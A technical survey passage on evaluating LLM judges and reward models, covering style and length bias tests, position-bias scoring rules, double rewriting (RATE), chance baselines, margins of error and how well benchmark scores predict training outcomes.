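Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, introduce JudgeReva-Standard, a benchmark that controls the type of error in the wrong answer as well as style and length. It starts from 2,092 questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. GPT-4o expanded the short answers into explanations of three to five sentences and then wrote a wrong version of each answer with one of four errors, 523 of each:

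- a fabrication adds one plausible but unsupported claim;
- a reversal flips one logical relation, such as cause and effect;
- an overclaim removes the hedging from a qualified statement;
- an omission deletes a necessary limit, such as the patients for whom a treatment is unsafe.

Each plain pair has two variants. In the polished variant, GPT-4o makes the writing more formal but keeps its length within 20% of the original. In the padded variant, GPT-4o stretches the wrong answer to about twice its length and leaves the right answer unchanged. This makes 6,276 pairs, and every judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

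The design corrects two weaknesses of RM-Bench. Padding adds words without removing facts from the right answer. Polishing hardly changes the length, so the benchmark can test tone and length separately.

Li and colleagues report the results as a *conditional accuracy profile*, a list of separate scores in place of one average. If D_c is the set of items that test condition c, then

CAP_c = the share of items in D_c on which the judge meets the requirement for c.

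Four scores cover the types of error, three cover style, length and response order, and one covers the judge's explanations. For style and length, the judge must be right on both the plain pair and its variant, so a judge that is consistently wrong gets no credit.

| Judge | Right on plain and polished | Right on plain and padded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 0.8 |
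| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 31.8 |

GPT-4o was right on at least 90.3% of the plain pairs, because it was right on that many in both the plain and polished forms. It was right on only 62.0% in both the plain and padded forms, so padding turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 28.3% of the items. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that minimum is under 1%, so the newer judges in this group are much harder to mislead with length, though some can still be misled.

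Like hard accuracy, these scores can't reveal a bias toward short answers such as SOLAR's, because only the wrong answer is padded. A judge with that bias would look robust. For the style score, GPT-4o polishes both answers, so the score measures whether a judge's verdict stays the same when the tone changes, but not whether the judge would choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one.

### Omissions and length

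When each error type was scored separately, judges that were better at detecting fabrications tended to be worse at detecting omissions, with a rank correlation of −0.86 across the seven judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right answer in 97% of the fabrication pairs but only 86% of the omission pairs. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer in 67% of the fabrication pairs and 95% of the omission pairs.

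Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy does not predict sensitivity to omissions. They found a weaker version of the pattern in a separate set of 139 harder pairs, where the rank correlation between overall accuracy and omission accuracy was −0.33. To make these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced a minor flaw into the right answer and added one or two true statements to the wrong one. Only 30 of the pairs contain an omission.

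The judges that did well on omissions may favour longer answers. Deleting a condition usually makes the wrong answer shorter, so a judge that favours length will tend to pick the right one without detecting what is missing. The other scores fit this explanation. GPT-4o-mini was the judge most easily misled by padding and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least, and across all seven judges the rank correlation between omission accuracy and the padding score is −0.75. Seven judges are too few to confirm the explanation, but a builder could test it by adding neutral words to the answers with omissions until both answers in each pair are equally long.

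Across the benchmark, most correct verdicts seem to come from finding the planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each of the seven judges and found that 622 of the 700 (89%) identified the error. The true share may be higher, because in a comparison with a human reviewer Sonnet rejected some good explanations, most often on omissions, but never accepted one that the reviewer rejected.

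The absolute scores depend heavily on which model writes the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the wrong answers for 200 of the same questions, every judge did worse on every type of error, by as much as 40 points on fabrications. GPT-4o had rated the two sets as equally subtle, so its ratings were a poor guide to difficulty. The judges ranked in the same order on fabrications and in a similar order on reversals and overclaims. Scores on JudgeReva-Standard are therefore best used to compare judges on the same items.

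### When existing pairs can be restyled

Restyling an existing benchmark would take less work than building a new one. Li and colleagues argue that this is sound only if both responses in a pair come from the same model and the label is objective. JudgeBench meets both conditions, but MT-Bench meets neither because it pairs responses from different models and its labels record what people preferred.

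The objection to preference labels is the stronger part of the argument. A person who preferred response A to response B judged the original texts, and may have chosen A partly for its clarity. If a rewrite makes B just as clear, the same person might now choose B, but the benchmark would still count A as better. A label that records which response gives the correct answer, such as 42, stays valid as long as the rewrite keeps the answer.

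Both responses in a pair should come from a single source mainly so that the effect of style can be measured. If a strong model wrote one response and a weak model the other, the objective label is still valid, but the styles already differ, and polishing both may change one more than the other. The researcher then can't tell how much of a change in the verdict comes from the polish and how much from the original difference. Li and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o to restyle JudgeBench's GPT-4o pairs so that the rewrites would not bring in another model's habits.

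By this standard, RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs were good candidates for restyling because they have a single source and objective labels. Its harmful safety prompts were weaker candidates because the two responses come from different models. But meeting both conditions is not sufficient, since GPT-4o still had to shorten the mathematics and code solutions to make them concise. A builder also has to check that each rewrite keeps the facts and the error that the label depends on.

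## Pairs that differ only in style

RM-Bench and JudgeReva-Standard restyle responses that already differ in substance. A simpler test uses *style-only pairs*, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in presentation. Any consistent preference between them is therefore an effect of style.

Builders mainly make these pairs by presenting an answer once in Markdown and once in plain prose, padding it with words that add no information, or paraphrasing it at about the same length. The first two methods test the effects of formatting and length. Paraphrasing tests whether any small change of wording can produce a preference.

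The right verdict on such a pair is a tie, if the prompt allows one. A judge that has to choose should pick each style about half the time. A judge choosing at random would pick the Markdown response in 35 or more of 50 pairs only about 0.3% of the time, so even a small set can reveal a strong preference.

Forcing a judge to choose between responses that differ only in style exaggerates weak preferences. A judge that slightly prefers Markdown may pick it in all 50 pairs, the same result as a judge whose choices depend almost entirely on Markdown. Allowing ties shows how often the judge states a preference, though this depends on how the prompt describes a tie. Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so for them the useful measure is the average difference in score.

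### Markdown against prose

*Judging the Judges* used 50 questions, with a Markdown answer and a prose answer to each from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five judges could answer A, B or tie. The study defines style bias as

b = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose,

which runs from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always Markdown).

In the first version of the study, the Markdown answer always came first. A judge that always picked the first response would have scored +1, the same as a judge that always picked Markdown. The style bias in that version ranged from 0.76 to 0.92.

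A revision added a mirrored copy of each pair, with the prose first. If s is a judge's preference for Markdown and q is its preference for the first response, the original pairs measure roughly s + q and the mirrored pairs roughly s − q, so their average is roughly s. With both orders included, the range became 0.10 to 0.76.

| Judge | Style bias, both orders | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
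|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Three of the judges still strongly prefer Markdown, but GPT-4o hardly does overall. If the earlier range covered all five judges, GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 with Markdown first. To average 0.10, it must have scored −0.56 or lower with prose first, which would mean that it mostly chose whichever response came first. Some of the drop may have another cause, because GPT-4o's verdicts also changed between the two versions on 400 MT-Bench pairs that nobody had mirrored. With the same basic prompt, it declared 34 ties on those pairs in the first version and 14 in the second.

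GPT-4o's low average also combines opposite preferences, as it favoured Markdown for mathematics and prose for creative writing. Reporting only the average would make it look as if formatting didn't affect this judge's verdicts. Each topic has only 10 questions, though, so the −0.15 for coding amounts to three verdicts out of 20.

The preference for Markdown is strongest on technical questions, where headings and code blocks may help a reader. To check whether they do, two people, one of them the study's author, read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The study excluded a third volunteer, who picked "Response 1" every time.

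The study counts the gap between judges' and people's preferences as bias. That is reasonable for a judge that should represent a range of readers, but the percentages don't quite establish bias. If 57% of readers preferred Markdown on every pair, a judge that always chose the more popular version would choose Markdown 100% of the time. Two readers are also too few to show whether people prefer Markdown on some topics and prose on others.

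### Padding and failed padding

The same study tested length with 50 pairs, each made of a base answer and an expanded version. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178, but 16 of the expansions were shorter than their base answers. The first version of the study still treated those 16 as the longer responses and concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers. When the revision compared actual word counts, three of the judges instead showed a preference for longer answers.

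If both versions used the same verdicts, we can use the two sets of scores to calculate how much of a judge's preference for longer responses comes from each type of pair. Let u be the judge's net votes for the longer response in the 34 pairs with a real expansion, and v the same count for the other 16. The corrected score is (u + v)/50. The original score reversed the sign for those 16 pairs, so it was (u − v)/50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, u + v = 20 and u − v = −12, so u = 4 and v = 16.

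| Judge | First version | Corrected | Net votes for longer, 34 real expansions | Net votes for longer, other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +6 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −3 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −7 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −22 | +16 |

In 16 pairs, the "expanded" response came out shorter than its source, and three judges chose the longer response every time. The shorter response may well have lost content, in which case the longer one was better and the pair differed in more than style. The study's control supports this reading. It cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

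On the 34 rewrites that actually expanded the answer, Llama and the two Gemini models chose the longer and shorter versions about equally often, although the study describes them as biased toward length. Claude showed the clearest preference, which was for the shorter answer. GPT-4o's row is less reliable because its verdicts changed elsewhere between versions. A builder can keep failed rewrites from skewing the results by measuring each one and discarding any that did not change as intended.

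### Identical and equivalent answers

A judge may also state a preference between two answers that don't differ. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls this *dark current*, after the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Its null pairs consist of two empty answers, two answers containing only spaces, or two identical answers with text. Dark current is the share of judgments on these pairs in which the judge picks a winner even though the prompt allows a tie.

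Llama 3.1 8B failed on 80 of 120 calls with identical answers (67%), while Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B failed on none. Empty or blank answers also made up 80 of the calls, so Llama may have handled identical real answers correctly and failed only on inputs that rarely occur in practice.

The study then used answers that contained text. Each of its 10 tasks has five requirements in a fixed order, and the response at level n meets the first n of them, from none at level 0 to all five at level 5. A higher-level response meets every requirement a lower one does and at least one more, so it is better on this checklist. The responses in each pair are within about 7% of each other in length, so a preference for longer answers should have little effect.

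Usami and colleagues wrote 60 style-only pairs, each containing two versions of a response that meet the same requirements in different words. The two versions differ by at most five words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Llama picked a winner in 100% of these judgments, Qwen 14B in 99% and Qwen 32B in 26%.

These percentages combine different kinds of behaviour. A judge that picks the same response in both orders may be reacting to its wording, whereas a judge that picks the same slot in both orders is reacting to position. The published rates correspond to these numbers of pairs:

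| Judge | Same response both times | Same slot both times | A winner in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Almost all of Llama's preferences were for a position, so its 100% is almost no evidence about style. Qwen 14B's results are harder to interpret. Usami and colleagues treat its 27 stable choices as sensitivity to wording, but a judge that chose at random on every call would produce about 30 pairs in each of the first two columns. Repeating each call would show whether the choices are stable. The Markdown pairs are easier to interpret because one version of each has a named feature, and random choices could not produce a large majority for Markdown across 50 questions.

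Identical answers are a poor test of position bias, because a judge can call two copies of a text a tie and still follow position when the texts differ slightly. Qwen 14B called every null pair a tie but followed position in about half of the paraphrase pairs. *Judging the Judges* used identical responses as its test and called position bias negligible because its judges scored 0.04 or less.

### Instructions to declare a tie

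Usami and colleagues tried to remove false preferences by using a stricter prompt to tell the judge, Qwen 32B, to declare a tie whenever the responses differed only in wording, fluency, length or other surface features.

| Type of pair | Basic prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal responses: judge picks a winner | 26% | 0% |
| One requirement apart: judge picks the better response | 94% | 50% |
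| Five requirements apart: judge picks the better response | 100% | 100% |

The strict prompt removed the false preferences, but it also made the judge miss half of the small real differences. In each of those misses, the judge declared a tie rather than picking the wrong response. Usami and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes how large a difference must be before the judge reports it, but does not make the judge better at detecting differences.

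A later version of the study found a similar drawback on 102 prompts from RewardBench 2. Judges built on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.6 met the study's limits for false preferences between identical answers, but with a strict prompt, neither chose the better response often enough to meet its standard.

So a judge's score on style-only pairs means little without its score on pairs with a small real difference under the same prompt.

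### Rewriting twice

All of these tests assume that a rewrite changes only what the builder asked for. Language models tend to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. If an original is untidy and its rewrite is tidy, comparing them measures tidiness as well as the intended feature.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) controls for the rewriter's incidental changes by rewriting each response twice. The first rewrite changes the feature being tested, and the second changes it back. The two rewrites are then compared with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so both should have the same incidental changes.

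Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. R is the reward, as before. The estimated effect of the feature is the average of

- R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) for responses that started with the feature,
- R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for responses that started without it.

The feature in the paper's example is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and has a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite began with "It" again, kept the correct spelling, and had the same reward of −5.6.

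Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Reber and colleagues repeated this on a large set of reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

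The researchers then applied double rewriting to several leading reward models. Length bias is usually measured by comparing the average reward of long and short responses in a dataset, but the long responses may also be better in other ways. Double rewriting showed much smaller effects of length, and the researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the usual comparison. They also tested the reward model from *OffsetBias*. It reduced length bias relative to an earlier model by less than the usual comparison suggested, and its training may have made it penalise complex answers.

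This finding weakens claims based on a correlation between length and reward. It does not refute the length effects in RM-Bench or JudgeReva-Standard, which compare versions of the same response.

The method assumes that the incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for Markdown, because RM-Bench's safety answers lost more than half their length when GPT-4o removed the Markdown.

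Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 for Markdown and 0.5 for a certain fact, and the rewriter drops that fact whenever it removes Markdown. A response that starts in Markdown loses the fact in the first rewrite, and the second rewrite does not restore it. The two rewrites differ by 0.3, the correct effect of Markdown. A response that starts as prose keeps the fact in the first rewrite and loses it in the second, so the difference is 0.8. RATE can report the two groups separately, and a builder should look at both. A gap between them may be genuine, as Reber and colleagues point out, but a rewriter that loses content in only one direction would also produce a gap.

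The same idea works for judges that compare responses side by side. A builder can turn a prose answer into Markdown, turn the result back into prose, and pair the Markdown version with the second prose version. People still have to read a sample of the pairs, because rewriting twice doesn't fix the problem if the rewriter misunderstood the feature.

### Whether the preference matters

A style-only pair measures the bonus a judge gives to a style, but not whether that bonus would outweigh an error. In RM-Bench's item about Schrödinger's cat, the extra clause decided the verdict only because the error lowered the score so little. If the error had lowered the score by a full point, the same preference for the longer text would not have changed the verdict. RM-Bench's gap between easy and hard accuracy does test whether style outweighs errors.

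The two kinds of test can also give different results. *Judging the Judges* found that GPT-4o had no preference for expanded answers (a score of −0.04). But when Li and colleagues padded only the wrong answer in each pair, GPT-4o's verdict changed from right to wrong on at least 28% of the items. The two studies used different questions and different padding, which may explain the difference. Even so, a builder who had relied on the style-only result would have approved a judge that padding can mislead.

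Some of these preferences are arguably not faults. A judge that picks the clearer of two equally correct answers follows the order Tan and colleagues propose, which puts substance before style. On this view, "tie" is the right verdict only if the builder has asked about substance alone, and the prompt should make that clear.

Even a legitimate preference can distort a ranking of models. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but only one uses Markdown. With a style bias of 0.76, and ties counted as half a win, the Markdown model would win 88% of the comparisons. *Judging the Judges* recommends converting responses to a common format before judging, especially for technical questions. This works if the ranking is meant to reflect content alone, but the conversion has to keep tables and code intact.

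## Scoring the pairs and what the scores predict

When a judge compares two responses, position bias can distort its score even if every gold label is correct. If the better response always came first, a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. A builder can show each pair once in a random order, which brings that judge down to about 50%. JudgeBench and LLMBar instead show each pair twice, once in each order. A judge that follows position then contradicts itself on every pair, so the builder can tell it apart from one that is right half the time. Showing both orders doubles the number of calls, and the builder has to decide how to count contradictory verdicts.

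### Three scoring rules

Tan and colleagues combine the two verdicts into one. A pair counts as right if the judge picks the correct response in both orders, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Every other outcome counts as wrong, including two ties and two contradictory verdicts. They reason that a judge with such results is guessing or can't reliably tell the responses apart.

Zeng and colleagues keep the two verdicts separate and report two figures for LLMBar. *Average accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, so a pair with contradictory verdicts earns half a point. *Positional agreement* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, right or wrong.

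Reward models score each response separately, so the third rule is simply that the better response must score higher.

The same behaviour earns very different scores under these rules. The figures below are arithmetic and assume that the judge can't declare a tie.

| Behaviour | JudgeBench rule | Average accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh in each order | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the same position | 0% | 50% | 0% |
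| Picks a response at random and keeps to it | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the worse response | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A judge that guesses independently in each order is right half the time in each, so it is right in both a quarter of the time. A reward model that assigns random scores behaves like the judge in the third row. Its scores don't change when the responses swap places, so its chance level is 50%.

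Ties raise the chance level for judges. Suppose a guessing judge declares a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either response with equal probability. It gets credit for two right verdicts or for one right verdict and one tie, so

chance level = (1 − t)²/4 + t(1 − t) = (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4.

This is 25% when t is 0 and reaches its maximum, 33%, when t is one third.

### What this does to the JudgeBench comparisons

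Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline for every score, but under their rule a judge that guesses without ties would get about 25%, and one that guesses with ties can reach 33%. They describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with the plain prompt as no better than guessing, although it is about twice the rate for guessing without ties. They also put eight fine-tuned judges, all but the two made by Skywork, significantly below the random baseline. Of those eight, only PandaLM, at 13.1%, is clearly below 25%. Two versions of JudgeLM scored 25.1% and 26.9%, about the same as guessing without ties. The other five scored between 34.9% and 40.3%, though the lowest of them are close to the 33% that guessing with ties can reach.

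The chance baseline matters most where the paper compares judges with reward models. On the 42 coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, and so did Llama 3.1 405B when used as a judge. Random scoring would give a reward model 50% but a judge only 25%, so Llama beat chance by a margin too large to be luck with that many pairs.

The paper also reports that a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a judge. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule. Assuming the judge never declared a tie, its accuracy averaged over the two orders could be as low as 40.9%, if it was wrong in both orders on every pair it failed, or as high as 70.4%, if it contradicted itself on all of them. If all pairs were equally hard and its two verdicts were independent, its accuracy in a single order would be the square root of 0.409, or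 64%, slightly above the reward model's score. The published scores therefore don't show which model was better at spotting errors.

The strict rule is still reasonable for some purposes. A judge whose verdict changes when the responses swap places is unreliable, and reward models avoid that fault. But a developer who plans to run the judge once per pair, in random order, will get its average accuracy across the two orders. Reporting both figures would serve readers who need consistency as well as those who need average accuracy.

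### Recovering the missing figure from LLMBar

LLMBar's two figures are enough to calculate how often a judge was right in both orders. Let r be the share of pairs on which it was right both times and m the share on which it contradicted itself. Then

- agreement = 1 − m,
- accuracy = r + m/2,
- and so r = accuracy − (1 − agreement)/2.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an average accuracy of 73.1% and an agreement of 89.0% on the adversarial set. It contradicted itself on the other 11.0% of pairs, getting one of the two answers right, so it was right both times on 73.1 − 5.5 = 67.6% of pairs and wrong both times on 21.4%.

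| Judge on the adversarial set | Accuracy | Agreement | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 73.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 with rules, metrics and reference | 82.8% | 88.2% | 76.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 with rules, reconciling both orders | 80.3% | 96.8% | 78.7% | 18.1% |
| SteamSHP | 31.1% | 88.8% | 25.5% | 63.3% |

In the third row, GPT-4 judges the pair in both orders and gives brief reasons. If the two verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and makes a final choice. This prompt has lower average accuracy than the one in the second row but gets a larger share of pairs right in both orders, so which prompt looks best depends on the scoring rule.

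The prompt in the second row works better for a developer who runs the judge in both orders and discards contradictory verdicts. With that prompt, 87% of the remaining verdicts are right, compared with 81% for the third row. The reconciling prompt seems to turn many of GPT-4's contradictions into consistent wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

SteamSHP, a small model trained to choose between two responses, was wrong both times on 63.3% of pairs, so the distractors consistently misled it. A single strict score would hide this. Under JudgeBench's rule, SteamSHP would appear to be guessing, because it was right both times on 25.5% of pairs, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

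Low agreement also makes an accuracy figure less informative. With a prompt that asked for brief reasoning, Falcon 180B agreed with itself on only 12% of pairs. Its average accuracy therefore had to fall between 44% and 56%, no matter how many of those 12% it judged correctly.

### One right answer among four

Adding more wrong responses also makes guessing less likely to succeed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which have one right response and three wrong ones. The judge or reward model has to rank the right response first, so the chance level is 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations with real users. The prompts cover six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with many right answers.

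Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first *RewardBench*. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank one right response above three wrong ones. Suppose a reward model ranks the right response above each wrong one 80% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would put the right response first on 0.8³, or 51%, of the prompts. Depending on how its errors overlap, the figure could be from 40% to 80%. A fall from 80% to 60% could therefore happen even if the wrong responses were no more convincing.

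Malik and colleagues scored language-model judges in two ways. In one, the judge saw all four responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10, which removed position bias but often produced ties. A judge that gave the top rating to both the right response and one wrong response got half a point. For each judge, the researchers report the higher of the two scores. This slightly favours judges over reward models, which could be scored in only one way.

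The questions with many right answers need a different rule. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Suppose it gives red 5.0, green 4.2 and brown 3.9. The ranking is correct, but the model loses credit because the gap between the two right answers (0.8) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.3). The same rule would suit style variants if a builder replaced the right answers with several presentations of one correct response.

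*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests ways of giving judges better instructions, does not address these questions. It shuffles the four responses and averages each judge's score over three runs. Shuffling prevents a judge from raising its score by always picking one position, but it doesn't show how often position decided the verdict.

### How far luck can move a score

If a judge is right on a share s of n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

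±1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

| Part of JudgeBench | Pairs | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 350 | ±5.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Knowledge | 154 | ±7.9 | ±6.3 |
| Mathematics | 56 | ±13.1 | ±10.5 |
| Coding | 42 | ±15.1 | ±12.1 |

GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the whole set and Llama 3.1 405B scored 56.9%, a difference of one pair. The formula is unreliable near 100%, where it gives a margin of almost zero. o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, but its true accuracy could be lower, since a judge that is right 93% of the time would get a perfect score on about one such test in 20.

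Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more precise than these margins suggest, because only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose judge A alone is right on 40 of 350 pairs and judge B alone on 24. A leads by 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about ±4.5. If A alone is right on 20 pairs and B alone on 4, the lead is the same but the margin of error shrinks to ±2.7. Readers can't calculate the margin of error from two overall scores, so benchmarks should publish each judge's verdict on every pair.

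RM-Bench makes nine overlapping comparisons per prompt, so the 1,161 results from its 129 chat prompts are not independent. If they were, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of ±2.9 points. If the nine results for each prompt always matched, the margin would be ±8.6 points, the same as for 129 separate pairs. The true margin probably lies between these values. A builder can estimate it by repeatedly drawing 129 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all nine results for each, and measuring how much the score varies.

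Averaging three runs, as *Beyond Rubrics* does, reduces the effect of randomness in the judge's output but not the uncertainty from having few questions. The study sets aside 100 prompts from each area to develop its instructions, which leaves only 60 of the 160 prompts about precise instructions for the test. A score of 50% on those 60 has a margin of error of about ±13 points.

### RM-Bench and the models trained with it

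A precise score is useful only if it predicts how well a judge or reward model works. Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench scores do this, using the four reward models from their comparison of preference collections. Each reward model had been used to train a language model by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). In PPO, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

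The researchers compared the reward models' RM-Bench scores with the trained models' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation. For the first RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three areas. Each model supplies three of the points, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval for RM-Bench's correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, and RewardBench's from −0.41 to 0.70. These intervals overlap so much that the data can't show which benchmark predicts better.

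Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, arguing that code responses tend to share a style. That is plausible, but being able to choose a measure for each area makes a high correlation easier to find.

They also report that reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced language models whose ratings depended less on length and Markdown. A test of style bias ought to predict this. But with four models, even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

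### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues collected far more data on a simpler use of reward models. They sampled 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak chat model, and had each of 113 reward models select the answer it scored highest. The questions came from seven existing tests, covering mathematics, code, factual recall, following instructions, general reasoning and open-ended chat. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

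The weak chat model was a deliberate choice, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that even a poor reward model would often pick a good one. The correlation therefore applies where the choice of reward model matters a great deal, and a developer with a stronger model should expect smaller differences between reward models.

A high correlation is unsurprising here because the benchmark and the use are nearly the same task. In both, the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses it did not help produce. The factuality questions predicted the results best, and the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

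The on-topic questions predicted less. Like LLMBar's pairs, they use wrong responses that answer a slightly different request. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the ability to spot such responses, and they don't conclude that this ability is unimportant. A chat model that answers a question 16 times will seldom answer a different question, so a reward model choosing among those answers rarely needs to detect this error.

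### Training a model

The same researchers also used 17 reward models to train a chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before this training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models were reasonably good and had the same starting point and training prompts as the chat model. These reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the chat models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the same tests. Above a certain level, a better RewardBench 2 score brought almost no improvement in the chat model.

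Five other reward models did well on the benchmark but were a poor match for the chat model being trained. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two were trained on preferences for a different set of prompts. One of the five had the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 and was also the best at picking among 16 answers, but the chat model trained with it reached only 54.5, barely above its starting point.

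The last three were made intentionally poor by training them on data with the preferences reversed. Malik and colleagues publish the scores of all 17 on several benchmarks, so readers can calculate how much the correlations depend on those three.

| Benchmark | Best of 16, without the three poor models | PPO, without the three poor models | PPO, all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 | 0.85 |
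| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 | 0.81 |

All three benchmarks identify the one thoroughly broken reward model, which produces the high correlations in the last column. Among the other 14, the correlation with PPO results is strongly negative. The mismatched reward models happened to have high scores, and there was little left to predict among the nine matched ones, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that high scores do harm. Evidently, a study can report almost any correlation depending on which reward models it includes.

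RM-Bench did better in the table as a guide to picking answers, outperforming both versions of RewardBench. This ranking of the benchmarks is tentative because it rests on 14 reward models, several of them closely related.

Training is harder to predict because it changes the responses. A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set, while PPO pushes the language model towards whatever earns a high reward, including kinds of response that the benchmark never contained. Malik and colleagues also cite research that found that training is affected by how widely a reward model's scores vary among responses to the same prompt, which accuracy doesn't measure. The reward model that separated the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat by 0.01 gets full credit for that pair, but so small a difference would do almost nothing to train a language model to give the true answer.

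They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Human votes on the trained models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge the results of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model, and programs check which responses are correct. The researchers generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly to avoid correct answers that were lucky guesses.

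The researchers then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the better one in a training pair, and a response of random rank became the worse one. They trained the copies on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

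All nine reward models were popular or high-scoring at the time. With the best of them, Llama 3.1 8B reached a rating of 1216, and with the worst, 1172, each with a margin of about 10 points. Four of the nine left it slightly below its original rating of 1178.

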